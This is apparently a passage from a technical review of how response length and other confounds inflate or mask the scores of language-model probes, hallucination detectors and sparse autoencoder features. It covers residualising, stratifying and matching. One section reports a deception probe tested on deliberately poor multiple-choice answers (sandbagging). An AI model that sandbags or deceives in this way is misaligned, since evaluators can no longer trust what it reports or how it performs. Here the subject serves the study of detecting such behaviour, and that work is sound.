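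A rise could also be legitimate, because a confound can mask a real signal. In the earlier example of 200 people, the voxel's value is 0 for both men with large brains and women with small brains. Regressing it on brain size gives all the men positive residuals and all the women negative residuals, because the voxel and brain size together determine a person's sex. Hamdan and colleagues call this information-reveal, as opposed to confound leakage.

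To distinguish between the two, Hamdan and colleagues shuffled each speech feature across people before the correction, which destroys any real relation between speech and ADHD. The shuffled features scored 0.51 without correction, as expected, but 0.84 after regressing out the depression score, so the correction must have leaked information about ADHD into them. All the speech features were continuous, so the researchers attribute the leakage to non-normal distributions.

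Hamdan and colleagues also ran a more extreme test on ten public datasets, using the label itself as the confound. A correct procedure should then remove everything useful for predicting the label, so scores should fall. After the correction, scores fell with linear models but rose in eight datasets with decision trees, seven with random forests, seven with small neural networks and five with a nonlinear support vector machine. They found no evidence of leakage in linear models but did not rule it out.

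They recommend that researchers who combine this kind of regression with nonlinear models first measure how strongly the confound relates to the features and the label, since strong confounds leak more. Researchers should then compare the scores with and without the correction, and investigate if the correction raises them. The shuffling test can provide evidence of leakage, and repeating it many times shows how much the result varies by chance. If leakage seems likely, they suggest considering other controls, such as stratification, though these have their own problems.

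A shuffling test can miss leakage. In one simulation by Hamdan and colleagues, the leak depended on how the feature's distribution differed between the two confound groups. Shuffling across both groups erased that difference and hid the leak, but shuffling within each group revealed it. They know of no procedure that can definitively exclude leakage.

The direction of the change is also weak evidence on its own. *Pitfalls in using ML to predict cognitive function performance* found that removing sex, age and education slightly improved predictions of performance on the Trail Making Test, a timed test of attention and mental flexibility. It attributes the improvement to leakage, citing the strong correlation between the confounds and the scores and the large number of features. That explanation is plausible, but information-reveal would also improve the predictions.

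### Consequences for language-model probes

The case for fitting the regression inside the training fold also applies to activations, because the reversal follows from the arithmetic of least squares and does not depend on what the features measure. Probes often have many dimensions and few examples, which makes the reversal worse. Di Cicco's study has several times more dimensions than tasks, which puts it in the range where the simulations showed clear effects, provided that the confound correlates strongly with the label. If a researcher residualises the whole dataset and the probe's score falls to chance, the procedure may be the cause, even if the activations contain information unrelated to length. A score that stays high despite the bias is easier to trust.

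We cannot infer from brain scans how much subsampling raises or lowers a probe's score, because that depends on which responses the researcher discards and on how the activations relate to length within each class. But subsampling discards data in both settings. Snoek and colleagues lost 46 percent of their grey-matter sample, and a probe with thousands of dimensions may become less accurate after such a reduction even if it never used length.

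Neither Snoek and colleagues nor Hamdan and colleagues tested confound leakage in language models. Their results suggest that the risk is low for linear probes such as Di Cicco's and higher for probes that use neural networks or decision trees. Activations can take values other than 0 and 1, but models often compute them in 16-bit formats that keep only a few significant digits. Subtracting a more precise prediction based on length could leave a trace of the length in the later digits, much as the averages did in the depression example. It is unknown whether a nonlinear probe could learn to use this trace.

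Leakage also complicates the search for nonlinear traces of length in residualised activations. If a neural network can predict length from the residuals, the original activations may have had a curved relation with length, or the subtraction may have introduced the information. To find out which, a researcher can shuffle the activations among the examples, keeping each example's length and label, and repeat the whole analysis. If the network still predicts length better than chance, that would point to leakage. The researcher can also test the correctness probe on the shuffled data, where its AUROC should be about 0.5. A value reliably below that would suggest that the regression used the test data, and a value above it would suggest leakage.

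## Hallucination detectors: comparing responses of similar length

A hallucination is a claim in a language model's response that is false or that the model's source material does not support. Hallucination detectors score responses by how likely they are to contain one. Some calculate the score from activations, as a probe does, while others use only the response's text or the probabilities the model assigned to its tokens. Response length can inflate the results of both kinds. Most detectors run on complete responses, so researchers know the length and can compare responses of similar length without subtracting anything from the activations.

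### Length as a rival detector

*The Illusion of Progress* (2025) made length a commonly suspected confound by testing it by itself as a hallucination detector. Two open models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, answered questions from three factual datasets, and GPT-4o mini judged the answers. Incorrect answers tended to be longer. The AUROC values below are averages over the three datasets.

| Score | What it uses | AUROC, Llama | AUROC, Mistral | Correlation with length, Llama | Correlation with length, Mistral |
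|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | Token probabilities | 0.784 | 0.635 | 0.84 | -0.42 |
| Length-normalised entropy | Token probabilities | 0.759 | 0.659 | 0.31 | -0.75 |
| Semantic entropy | Sampled answers, grouped by meaning | 0.773 | 0.732 | 0.44 | 0.63 |
| Eigenscore | Activations | 0.747 | 0.694 | 0.83 | 0.89 |
| eRank | Activations | 0.678 | 0.697 | 0.76 | 0.80 |
| Length of one answer | Length | 0.671 | 0.693 | | |
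| Average length of ten answers | Length | 0.721 | 0.713 | | |
| Standard deviation of ten lengths | Length | 0.751 | 0.610 | | |

For Mistral, the length of a single answer did as well as Eigenscore, and the average length of ten answers beat every detector except semantic entropy. For Llama, the length of a single answer did much worse than perplexity and semantic entropy. The standard deviation of the ten lengths did better, but it may measure more than length. Ten answers that differ in length probably also differ in content, and semantic entropy measures disagreement between sampled answers.

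Eigenscore and eRank correlate with response length too strongly for the only reason to be that the scores and length are both related to errors. If that were the only connection, the correlation between score and length would be the product of their separate correlations with correctness. It could then be no larger than the correlation between length and correctness, which is about a third when length has an AUROC near 0.7. The observed correlations are between 0.76 and 0.89, so these detectors must also depend on length in some other way. For eRank, part of the reason may be that it estimates how many dimensions a set of activation vectors spans, and a longer answer can supply more vectors.

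### When the judge also depends on length

An answer's length can predict whether it is labelled a hallucination, even when length is unrelated to correctness. Many earlier evaluations used ROUGE-L, which measures how closely an answer's wording matches a reference answer, and labelled answers scoring below 0.3 as hallucinations. If the reference has three words and an answer of n words contains all three in order, the score is 6/(3 + n). Any such answer longer than 17 words is therefore labelled a hallucination, even if it is correct.

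This mistake benefits every detector that depends on length. Suppose that half of 100 short answers and half of 100 long ones are correct, so length doesn't predict correctness. If the judge wrongly rejects 30 of the 50 correct long answers, it accepts 50 short answers and 20 long ones. Ranking short answers above long ones then gives an AUROC of 0.66, instead of the 0.5 it would give with the right labels.

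Santilli, Golinski and colleagues (2025) showed in *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* that AUROC is systematically distorted whenever both the score and the judge depend on length. According to Althoubi's summary in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026), they used token count as a score and found that it was competitive under judges such as ROUGE-L but came last under a judge insensitive to length.

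The results in *The Illusion of Progress* suggest that the distortion can be large. On one dataset, switching from ROUGE-L labels to GPT-4o mini labels lowered perplexity's AUROC for Mistral from 0.852 to 0.584 and Eigenscore's from 0.873 to 0.669. In a sample of 200 answers, GPT-4o mini agreed with human annotators far more often than ROUGE-L did. Comparing only answers of similar length would remove most of the inflation in detector scores, but it would not correct the wrong labels.

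### Hedging words after subtracting length

To avoid a judge whose verdicts depend on response length, Althoubi checked final answers for an exact match. Eight open models each attempted the 500 problems of MATH-500 eight times. Length alone predicted correctness with an AUROC between 0.838 and 0.929, depending on the model. Truncation cannot explain this, since fewer than 1 percent of the responses reached the limit of 32,768 tokens. On two multiple-choice benchmarks, length was a much weaker predictor, with an AUROC between 0.521 and 0.798. Althoubi attributes the difference to the answer format, because length varies widely with difficulty in open-ended mathematics.

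Scores that seem to measure something else can also depend on length. Althoubi counted hedging words such as "maybe", "wait" and "perhaps", and treated fewer of them as a sign of confidence. For Qwen3-8B on MATH-500, the count had an AUROC of 0.807, which fell to 0.474 when Althoubi residualised on length. Althoubi used the ranks of the counts and lengths instead of their raw values, which works better when the relation is monotonic but not linear.

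Althoubi concludes that hedging counts only reflect response length. An AUROC of 0.474 fits this conclusion, since only about 4 percent of this model's responses were wrong, and with so few errors sampling noise could easily produce a deviation of 0.026 from chance. But the number of hedging words per token still had an AUROC of 0.611, so how much of the signal remains depends on the method used to control for length.

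For Gemma-3-12B, the same residualising lowered the AUROC from 0.467 to 0.148, which is too far below chance to dismiss as noise. Taken at face value, this result means that among responses of similar length, those with more hedging were more often correct. This could happen if, for example, the model hedges when it checks its work. The cause of the reversal in the brain-scan study does not apply here, because counting words involves no training.

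The subtraction itself may be the cause. Suppose most of Gemma's responses contain no hedging words, so their raw counts are tied at zero. If the regression predicts more hedging in longer responses, a long response with no hedging falls further below its prediction than a short one does, and its residual is treated as more confident. However small the slope, the residual then breaks the ties by ranking longer responses as more likely to be correct. Ranking shorter responses higher gave an AUROC of 0.893 for this model, so the reverse ranking would give 0.107, which is not far from 0.148.

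Comparing the raw counts of responses of similar length could distinguish these explanations. Responses with equal counts would stay tied, so the AUROC would be near 0.5 if the subtraction caused the low value, and well below 0.5 if correct responses contain more hedging.

### Stratified comparison

A stratified comparison takes three steps:

1. Sort the responses by length and divide them into bands. Researchers often choose bands with equal numbers of responses, such as quartiles (four bands) or quintiles (five).
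2. Calculate the AUROC in each band, using only pairs of one correct and one wrong response from that band.
3. Average the results over the bands.

Suppose 200 responses fall into two bands:

| | Correct | Wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Short | 80 | 20 |
| Long | 20 | 80 |

Suppose a score depends only on whether a response is short or long, and ranks short ones higher. There are 100 × 100 = 10,000 pairs of one correct and one wrong response. The score ranks the correct response higher in the 80 × 80 = 6,400 pairs where it is short and the wrong one is long. It ranks the wrong response higher in the 20 × 20 = 400 pairs where the lengths are reversed, and the other 3,200 pairs are ties. Counting ties as half, the AUROC is (6,400 + 1,600)/10,000 = 0.80. Within each length band every pair is a tie, so the AUROC is 0.5 in both bands and the stratified result is also 0.5.

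The weights in step 3 matter when a detector works better at some lengths than at others. Suppose a detector's AUROC is 0.9 in a short band with 90 correct and 10 wrong responses, and 0.6 in a long band with 50 of each. Equal weights give 0.75. Weighting by the number of pairs of one correct and one wrong response (900 and 2,500) gives 0.68, which is the probability that the detector correctly ranks a randomly chosen pair from the same band. Weighting by the number of correct responses gives 0.79, and weighting by the number of wrong ones gives 0.65. All four averages are legitimate, so a study needs to state which one it used, and preferably also give the result for each band.

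At some lengths, the responses may be all correct or all wrong. If every response above 5,000 tokens is wrong, a band of such responses contains no pairs of correct and wrong responses, so its AUROC is undefined. The average then leaves out this band and applies only to shorter responses. Widening the band to include some correct responses would create pairs, but most would compare a shorter correct response with a longer wrong one, which brings back the effect of length.

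### How narrow the bands need to be

Even a band that contains both classes at most lengths leaves some differences in length. Cochran (1968), in *The Effectiveness of Adjustment by Subclassification in Removing Bias in Observational Studies*, calculated how much bias remains after this kind of comparison. He considered problems such as comparing the death rates of smokers and non-smokers who differ in age. For a normally distributed variable and bands of equal size, the share of the bias removed is:

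| Number of bands | Bias removed |
|---|---|
| 2 | 64% |
| 3 | 79% |
| 4 | 86% |
| 5 | 90% |

These figures assume that the two groups differ only slightly in the variable and that the outcome changes linearly with it. The share of bias that remains is then the share of the variable's variance that lies within the bands. Each additional band removes less bias than the one before, which is why five became a common choice.

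Cochran's percentages refer to differences between averages, so they are only a rough guide to AUROC. Response lengths are also usually skewed by a few very long responses, which makes the top band much wider than the others. A direct check is to calculate the AUROC of length alone within each band. If it is clearly above 0.5, the bands are too wide, and a detector could still benefit from length.

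### Length-matched subsampling

Matching can use the same bands. In each band, the researcher randomly drops responses from the larger class until there are equal numbers of correct and wrong responses. In the example of 200 responses, this leaves 20 correct and 20 wrong in each band, or 80 in total. The score that detects only length then has an AUROC of 0.5 across all 80.

Nearest-neighbour matching pairs individual responses directly, without bands. The researcher takes each response from the smaller class, finds the unused response from the other class that is closest in length, and keeps the pair if the difference is below a maximum distance. Suppose the correct responses have 200, 310 and 900 tokens, the wrong ones have 220, 330, 340 and 1,500, and the maximum distance is 50. The matches are 200 with 220 and 310 with 330. The researcher discards the other three responses, including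 the correct one with 900 tokens, which has no wrong response within 50 tokens of its length.

A smaller maximum difference in length gives closer matches but discards more data. A fixed limit in tokens may also be too loose for short responses and too strict for long ones, since 50 tokens is a large difference between responses of about 100 tokens but a trivial one between responses of about 5,000. Limiting the ratio of the lengths instead avoids this problem.

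Researchers gain little from discarding responses if they only want to evaluate an existing detector. In the example, the stratified comparison uses all 200 responses and 3,200 pairs from the same band, while matching leaves 80 responses and 800 such pairs. Randomly discarding responses within a band does not change the expected AUROC for that band, but it makes the estimate less precise. Matching is more useful before training a probe, because length then no longer helps predict the labels in the training data.

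### Why accuracy in a matched sample describes a different population

Janes and Pepe (2008), in *Matching in Studies of Classification Accuracy*, analysed a similar design in medicine. Researchers testing a marker for a disease often choose healthy people who match the patients in age or another variable. Janes and Pepe found that the analysis must still adjust for the matched variable, because an unadjusted measure of accuracy can be biased.

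For example, suppose a detector scores the 200 responses by giving 4 to short correct ones, 3 to short wrong ones, 2 to long correct ones and 1 to long wrong ones. The score depends on length, but it also separates correct from wrong responses perfectly within each length band.

| Comparison | AUROC |
|---|---|
| All 200 responses, all pairs | 0.96 |
| 80 matched responses, all pairs | 0.75 |
| Pairs from the same band, with or without matching | 1.00 |

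The detector makes mistakes only when it compares a long correct response with a short wrong one. Such pairs make up 4% of the original data (400 of 10,000) but 25% of the matched sample (400 of 1,600). Their share rises because matching keeps all the long correct and short wrong responses, which are unusual in the original data, and discards most of the short correct and long wrong ones.

The 0.96 measures how well the detector ranks responses as they actually occur, and the 1.00 measures how well it ranks responses of a given length. As in the brain-size example, the matched result, here 0.75, applies only where the matched variable and the label are unrelated. But this one understates performance in the original data, whereas the brain-size result overstated it. To measure performance at a given length, researchers should average over bands even after matching.

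Janes and Pepe also found that matching makes it much harder to estimate how much a marker adds to the matched variable. In the original example, length alone has an AUROC of 0.80, so the detector improves on it by 0.16. The matched sample cannot show this improvement, because matching reduces the AUROC of length to 0.5.

### Forty-six estimators on responses of varying length

Three studies from 2026 compared detectors among responses of similar length. The broadest, *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (Agnimo, Korba and colleagues, 2026), tested 46 scores of a model's uncertainty. Its length analysis used RAGTruth, a dataset where human annotators marked the passages in each response that the source text did not support.

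For Llama-2-13B, the share of responses with a hallucination rose from 27 percent in the shortest fifth to 85 percent in the longest. Token count predicted hallucination with an AUROC of 0.75, higher than any of the uncertainty scores. Among responses in the same fifth, its AUROC averaged 0.54 to 0.57, so grouping responses by length removed most, but not all, of the effect of length.

Length may be a real cause of hallucinations under this definition, since one unsupported passage is enough for a response to count as hallucinated. If each sentence had an independent 5 percent chance of containing such a passage, a response of 5 sentences would have a 23 percent chance of counting as hallucinated, and a response of 20 sentences would have a 64 percent chance. In that case length is a mediator, and comparing responses of similar length removes part of the true risk from the comparison.

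Maximum sequence probability, which uses only output probabilities, and a related score had AUROCs between 0.64 and 0.75 in all five quintiles for Mistral-7B. Both scores were near or below chance for the two Llama models. AttentionScore uses the model's internal attention weights, which determine how much each token draws on earlier ones. For Llama-2-13B, its AUROC ranged from 0.50 to 0.77 across the quintiles and improved with length. An average over the quintiles would hide that it was no better than chance at some lengths and fairly good at others.

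### A detector that uses activations against one that uses text

*Actionable Hallucination Detection* (Vijayvargiya and Lokesh, 2026) studies errors in tool calls, the commands a model sends to other software. If a user asks to book a flight without giving a date and the model makes one up, the call contains a hallucination. The paper's detector, the Latent Critic, is a small set of additional weights for Qwen3-4B that modifies the model's activations and then identifies the invented detail. The paper compares it with an External Judge, a model of similar size trained on the same data that receives only the text.

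| Length of call in characters | Share with errors | AUROC, Latent Critic | AUROC, External Judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51 to 89 | 0.447 | 0.966 ± 0.018 | 0.894 ± 0.042 |
| 90 to 127 | 0.608 | 0.965 ± 0.023 | 0.926 ± 0.029 |
| 128 to 173 | 0.584 | 0.980 ± 0.016 | 0.968 ± 0.019 |
| 174 to 853 | 0.697 | 0.955 ± 0.025 | 0.903 ± 0.040 |
| 292 or more (longest tenth) | 0.645 | 0.865 ± 0.080 | 0.803 ± 0.106 |

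The Latent Critic scores higher in every row, but its lead in the third quartile is only 0.012. The longest tenth contains 31 calls, about 20 with errors and 11 without, so the difference there could be due to chance, as Vijayvargiya and Lokesh acknowledge. Lengths also vary more in the top quartile, where the longest calls are nearly five times as long as the shortest, compared with less than twice as long in each of the other quartiles.

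Length was unlikely to explain these results. The shares of errors in the table imply that a score based only on a call's length quartile would have an AUROC of about 0.59, far below either detector. The comparison is therefore good evidence that the Latent Critic does not depend on differences in length between quartiles. It does not extend to ordinary probes, because the length analysis did not include the linear probe on the unmodified activations, which did much worse in the study's main test.

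### An entropy score that grows with length

Baghaei Potraghloo, Heidari Sorkhehdizaj and colleagues (2026), in *Free Lunch Uncertainty*, tested scores that use only output probabilities. A model writes many candidate responses in parallel, and at each token the method measures how widely the model spreads probability over the possible next tokens. The measure is Rényi entropy, a family of entropies whose order determines how much the less likely tokens count. The score adds up these values over the whole response, so it tends to grow with length. On MATH-500, the best version, of order 1/2, compared with other scores as follows:

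| AUROC | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rényi entropy of order 1/2 | 0.836 | 0.850 | 0.834 | 0.884 |
| Log-probability of the response | 0.810 | 0.805 | 0.801 | 0.862 |
| Average entropy per token | 0.714 | 0.699 | 0.531 | 0.390 |
| Length | 0.690 | 0.678 | 0.722 | 0.852 |

The Rényi score beat log-probability by 0.030 to 0.050 within length quartiles and by 0.022 to 0.044 over all pairs. On the grade-school problems of GSM8K, its lead was 0.020 to 0.052 within quartiles and 0.023 to 0.041 overall. So differences in length between quartiles do not explain its advantage. But log-probability is also a sum over tokens and may benefit from length too, so this stable lead does not show how accurate either score is at a given length.

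Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues found stronger evidence using a related version of the score. They divided the problems in each length quartile into halves with high and low entropy. The model's accuracy was 18 to 39 points lower in the high-entropy half on MATH-500 and 13 to 29 points lower on GSM8K, so the score predicts errors even among responses of roughly similar length.

Dividing an uncertainty score by response length does not reliably control for length. For Llama, the sum of token entropies had an AUROC of 0.866, but the average entropy per token had an AUROC of 0.390. Wrong responses were usually longer, and the division made many of them appear more certain than correct ones. An AUROC below chance can therefore also result from overcorrecting for length.

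The quartiles still mix easy and hard problems, so part of the gap in accuracy may reflect difficulty. Only comparing responses to the same problem would hold difficulty fixed.

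## Sparse autoencoder features: counts, maxima and averages over tokens

For Llama's responses, the sum of the token entropies predicted errors far better than their average. How values are combined across tokens matters especially for sparse autoencoder features, because each feature is active on few tokens.

A sparse autoencoder is a small neural network that rewrites an activation vector h as a combination of a few directions from a large dictionary. Its encoder computes a long list of numbers f, most of them zero, and its decoder tries to rebuild h from them:

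f = σ(W₁h + b₁), ĥ = W₂f + b₂

Here σ sets low values to zero, ĥ is the rebuilt vector, and training sets the weights W and constants b. Training rewards accurate rebuilding and penalises nonzero entries in f. Each entry of f is a feature, and the matching column of W₂ is its direction in the activations. Researchers hope each feature corresponds to something a person can name, such as legal language or expressions of doubt. Karne (2026), in *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize*, used autoencoders with 16,384 features, of which about 10 to 20 are active on a typical token.

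### Why a feature unrelated to length can still reveal it

Suppose a feature is active on one token in 1,000, entirely at random, and always has the value 1 when active. The chance that it appears at least once in n tokens is 1 − 0.999ⁿ, which is 18 percent for 200 tokens and 86 percent for 2,000. Now suppose that every correct response has 200 tokens and every wrong one has 2,000. The feature's value for the whole response then predicts errors under most kinds of token aggregation:

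| Aggregation | Expected value, 200 tokens | Expected value, 2,000 tokens | AUROC for wrong responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 0.18 | 0.86 | 0.84 |
| Sum | 0.2 | 2 | 0.89 |
| Average | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.76 |
| Last token | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.50 |

The sum does best because it also counts repeated appearances. *Sparse Autoencoder Features for Classifications and Transferability* (2025) keeps the N largest feature values at each token and sums them over the text. With N = 10, a 200-token text contributes up to 2,000 nonzero values and a 2,000-token text up to 20,000.

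Repeating the same value doesn't raise a feature's maximum, but a longer response has more tokens on which a high value can occur. This effect is even stronger if the feature takes a different random value on every token. In a pair of responses with 200 and 2,000 tokens, the highest of the 2,200 values is then equally likely to be at any token, so it falls in the longer response with probability 2,000/2,200, or 0.91.

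The average has the same expected value at both lengths, yet its AUROC is 0.76. The feature never appears in 82 percent of short responses, so their average is exactly zero, while 86 percent of long responses have an average slightly above zero. Residualising on length would not help, because there is no difference in expected value to subtract. Comparing responses of similar length would bring the AUROC down to 0.5.

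Averaging works better for common features, but the averages still vary more among short responses than long ones. If a feature is active on a fifth of tokens at random, its average has a standard deviation of 0.028 over 200 tokens and 0.009 over 2,000. About 5 percent of the short responses have an average of at least 0.25, and almost none of the long ones do. A researcher who inspects the highest-scoring responses will therefore see only short ones, even though the AUROC is close to 0.5.

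Length doesn't affect the last token in this example only because the feature is random. In a real response, activations encode the token's position, so a feature that depends on position would reveal length directly. If a token limit cuts the response off, the last token also isn't the end of an answer.

Researchers usually choose an aggregation for reasons other than length. *Follow the Features* (2026) uses the last token because it is the only one that can draw on all the others. Karne measured how much the sets of active features overlap between translations and rewordings of a sentence, and only the last token cleanly separated matching sentences from unrelated ones. To limit the effect of length, Karne kept each unrelated sentence within three words of the original's length. When Karne rewrote Serbian sentences in another alphabet, the overlap had almost no correlation with the change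 in token count.

The choice of aggregation can change accuracy for reasons unrelated to length. *Pool Me Wisely* (2025) reports that on a banking classification task, Qwen2.5-14B's activations gave 34.5 percent accuracy with the last token and 85.4 percent with the average. For next-token prediction, accuracy was 91.0 percent with the last token and 53.9 percent with the average. A difference in score between aggregations is therefore not, by itself, evidence of a length effect.

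Length can have a large effect on averages and maxima when texts are very long. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained probes on the activations of short prompts to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. They also tested the probes on prompts padded with computer code, of which the harmless ones averaged more than 900,000 tokens. A linear probe that averaged over tokens missed 14 percent of short attacks and 99 percent of long ones, because a short request barely changes the average of so many tokens. A probe that used maxima missed none of the long attacks but flagged 82 percent of the long harmless prompts, compared with 1 percent of the short ones. A probe that took weighted averages over windows of ten tokens and used the highest one missed 3 percent of the long attacks and flagged 1 percent of the long harmless prompts.

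### Finding features that vary with length

In *Feature-Level Insights into Artificial Text Detection with Sparse Autoencoders*, Kuznetsov, Kushnareva and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers to distinguish machine-written from human-written text. The classifiers used features of Gemma-2-2B, a small open model, summed over all tokens. Some of the models that generated the texts wrote much less than others, so length could help the classifiers. The researchers looked for the features most sensitive to length.

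Their search took four steps:

1. Take only human-written texts, from domains with more than 1,000 texts each.
2. In each domain, select the longest tenth and the shortest tenth.
3. Calculate each feature's average value in both groups, and list the ten features with the largest differences.
4. Keep the features that appear on the list of every domain.

Using only human texts keeps differences between human and machine writing from affecting the result. Comparing within domains and intersecting the lists guards against differences in topic, such as a domain where the long texts are about medicine and the short ones about sport. Only four features passed in the three layers for which the study lists results, two in layer 16 and one each in layers 18 and 20.

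Features outside this short list can also depend on length, because almost any feature's sum grows with the number of tokens. Step 3 favours the features with the largest values. If one feature adds 2 per token and another adds 0.01, an extra 1,000 tokens raises the first sum by 2,000 and the second by 10, although both are exactly proportional to length. Dividing each difference by the feature's standard deviation would put the differences on the same scale.

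A feature can also pass the test without detecting length. The researchers checked feature 1033, one of the two in layer 16, by hand and found that it also responded to the marks that introduce headings. Long texts probably contain more headings, which may be why the feature's sum differed so much between the two groups.

Kuznetsov and colleagues report that the features most useful for detection overlap little with those sensitive to length and other superficial properties. But they are inconsistent about two layer 16 features that are among the best at detecting text from the GPT and Bloom model families. They describe both as very sensitive to sentence length in the main text but list them under unusual punctuation in the appendix, so it is unclear how much these two features depend on length.

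The choice of aggregation also complicates the study's main comparison. Classifiers that used autoencoder features did better than those that used the original activations, and the researchers suggest that separating the activations into features helped. But they summed the features and averaged the activations, so the features carried more information about length. Summing both, or averaging both, would show how much of the advantage remains.

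### Long and short responses in the autoencoder's dictionary

In *Fantastic Reasoning Behaviors and Where to Find Them*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found a pattern related to length in the autoencoder itself. They trained an autoencoder with 2,048 features on responses to 500 MATH problems from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small reasoning model. They split each response into steps and used one activation vector per step, taken from the token that separates that step from the next.

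To study length, Zhang and colleagues compared responses of under 1,000 tokens with those of over 8,000. They found the features most active in each group and plotted their dictionary directions on a two-dimensional map that places similar directions close together. The directions formed two clusters, a compact one for short responses and a more dispersed one for long ones. The separation was weak in early layers and clearer in middle and late layers.

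Problem difficulty could produce the same clusters, because harder problems tend to get longer responses and may also differ in subject and notation. A feature that detects geometry would belong to the long cluster if the geometry problems in the sample were harder. The cutoffs make this more likely because they exclude every response between 1,000 and 8,000 tokens, which can also make a gradual change with length look like two separate groups.

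The long group's cluster may also be more dispersed because the study measures a feature's activity by its highest value. A long response has many more steps in which a feature can reach a high value by chance, which could bring a wider variety of features into the long group. Position may matter too, since only long responses have steps beyond the first 1,000 tokens.

Some features may be related to length because they affect it. Zhang and colleagues identified features that were active when the model re-examined its earlier reasoning, and strengthened or weakened their combined direction during generation. On problems from a 2025 mathematics competition, the number of re-examination steps ranged from 58.6 to 166.9 with intervention, compared with 90.5 without it. In a worked example, strengthening the direction lengthened the response and weakening it shortened the response. A feature that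 detects re-examination will therefore be associated with long responses even if it does not separately measure length.

Comparing long and short responses to the same problem, using only steps from the first 1,000 tokens, would rule out difficulty and most of the effect of position as explanations for the clusters. If the clusters remained, they would be better evidence that the autoencoder represents something related to the length of the whole response.

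### Cue words in texts of equal length

Equal lengths do not guarantee that a feature represents what its name suggests. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) tested features that appear to detect reasoning. They compared texts containing step-by-step reasoning with ordinary web text and took each feature's maximum over tokens, partly to reduce its sensitivity to length. They also cut every text into 64-token pieces, since the maximum alone would not have been enough to control for length, as the example of the random feature shows.

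For each combination of model, layer and dataset, the analysis used the 100 features that differed most between the two kinds of text. Their average difference was between 0.68 and 1.04 standard deviations in the main experiments. Length could not explain these differences, so a researcher who controlled only for length might have concluded that the features detect reasoning.

Ma and colleagues then inserted a few of the words that most activated each feature into ordinary text that contained no reasoning. In the main experiments, this significantly raised the activity of 45 to 90 percent of the features. The effect was large, at least 0.8 standard deviations, for 23 to 66 percent. The effect was weaker in two older models, Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, averaging between 0.21 and 0.29 standard deviations.

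The study used a language model, Gemini 3 Pro, to search for counterexamples for 248 features that did not respond to inserted words. The model wrote texts that contained no reasoning but still activated a feature, and reworded reasoning texts so that the feature stopped responding. None of the 248 features met the study's criteria for a genuine reasoning feature. Many responded to stock phrases such as "Let's break down" or to a formal academic style.

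These criteria are strict because a feature fails if it responds to both reasoning and a common phrase. Ma and colleagues do not rule out such features, or information about reasoning spread over many features. They do show that a feature can separate reasoning from other text by detecting cue words.

No length control removes this problem. Suppose a feature detects only the word "wait", which appears in 60 percent of reasoning texts and 5 percent of other texts of the same length. The feature's maximum has an AUROC of 0.5 + (0.60 − 0.05)/2, or about 0.78, and matching on length does not change it. Ma and colleagues edited the texts because inserting or removing the word while leaving the reasoning unchanged would show that the feature responds to the word rather than to the reasoning.

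### Replacing responses with a fixed template

Editing the responses can also show how much a probe's result depends on token aggregation. A September 2026 experiment did this with a deception probe that used a model's ordinary activations instead of autoencoder features. The probe was a logistic regression trained on 287 role-playing dialogues with honest and deceptive responses. It was tested on 912 responses to multiple-choice questions, including some deliberately poor answers (sandbagging).

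The experimenter replaced each test response with a fixed sentence that stated the same selected answer, and kept the original label. One probe averaged the activations over all the tokens of the response, and a separately trained one averaged over the last four. The AUROC for identifying deceptive responses moved in opposite directions:

| Tokens averaged | Original responses | Fixed template | Change |
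|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.221 | 0.428 | +0.207 |
| Last four | 0.577 | 0.385 | -0.192 |

The two changes differ by 0.400, with a 95 percent interval from 0.350 to 0.448. The interval accounts for variation in the test examples but not in probe training. Correcting an error in how the training dialogues were split changed the difference only slightly, to 0.395. The experimenter had chosen the last four tokens during exploratory work on another model and fixed the main comparison before analysing Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct.

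With the original responses, averaging over all tokens made the probe rank most honest responses as more deceptive than the sandbagging ones. Length might contribute to this reversal, because the template made the responses almost equally long and moved the AUROC towards 0.5. But the template also removed the original reasoning, changed the wording and moved the answer to the end, and any of these changes could have had the same effect. Length differences also cannot fully explain the reversal, because the AUROC stayed below 0.5 even with the template.

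The questions are another possible explanation. A score based only on the question's source dataset had an AUROC of 0.946, and a response's activations can carry information about the question before it. The opposite changes also appeared within each dataset, which makes this explanation less likely, but some datasets had very few examples of one class.

The confirmation covers one held-out model from the same family as the exploratory model that guided the design. In exploratory tests on Gemma-2-9B, which is from a different family, the template had almost no effect when the probe averaged over all tokens. The Llama result is good evidence that aggregation mattered for this model and template, but it does not isolate the effect of length. A more direct test would use several templates that differ in length but keep the answer in the same final position.

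## Types of reasoning: when a control variable is the label itself

In the deception experiment, a question's source dataset predicted the label almost perfectly. Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) studied a case where it predicts the label exactly. In *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode*, they asked whether a language model represents three types of reasoning differently. Deduction draws conclusions that must be true if the premises are, induction generalises from examples, and abduction looks for the best explanation of an observation.

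The model, Qwen3-14B, has 40 layers and 5,120 numbers in each activation vector. It attempted 250 tasks from each of three benchmarks, and the researchers labelled every task with the type of reasoning its benchmark is meant to test:

| Benchmark | Label | Task | Options | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LogiQA 2.0 | Deductive | Logic questions about a passage | 4 | 73.2% |
| ARC-Challenge | Inductive | Science questions | 4 | 93.6% |
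| αNLI | Abductive | Choosing the hypothesis that best explains two observations | 2 | 91.2% |

Sahoo and colleagues trained a logistic regression to predict the label from the activations at the last token of the prompt. Its accuracy was highest at layer 32, where it reached 100 percent. They then residualised the activations on the source dataset, the number of answer options and the response length, and trained a new probe on the residuals. Its accuracy was about 33.5 percent, close to the 33.3 percent expected by chance. They conclude that the separation between the three types is entirely due to format, but accuracy would have fallen to about chance whatever the activations represented.

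### Why the score had to fall

Researchers include the source dataset in a regression by adding one yes-or-no variable per dataset. Least squares then produces residuals that average zero within each dataset, whatever other variables the regression contains. Here each dataset contains only one type of reasoning, so the residuals also average zero within each type.

For example, suppose there are two tasks per dataset and the activations have one dimension:

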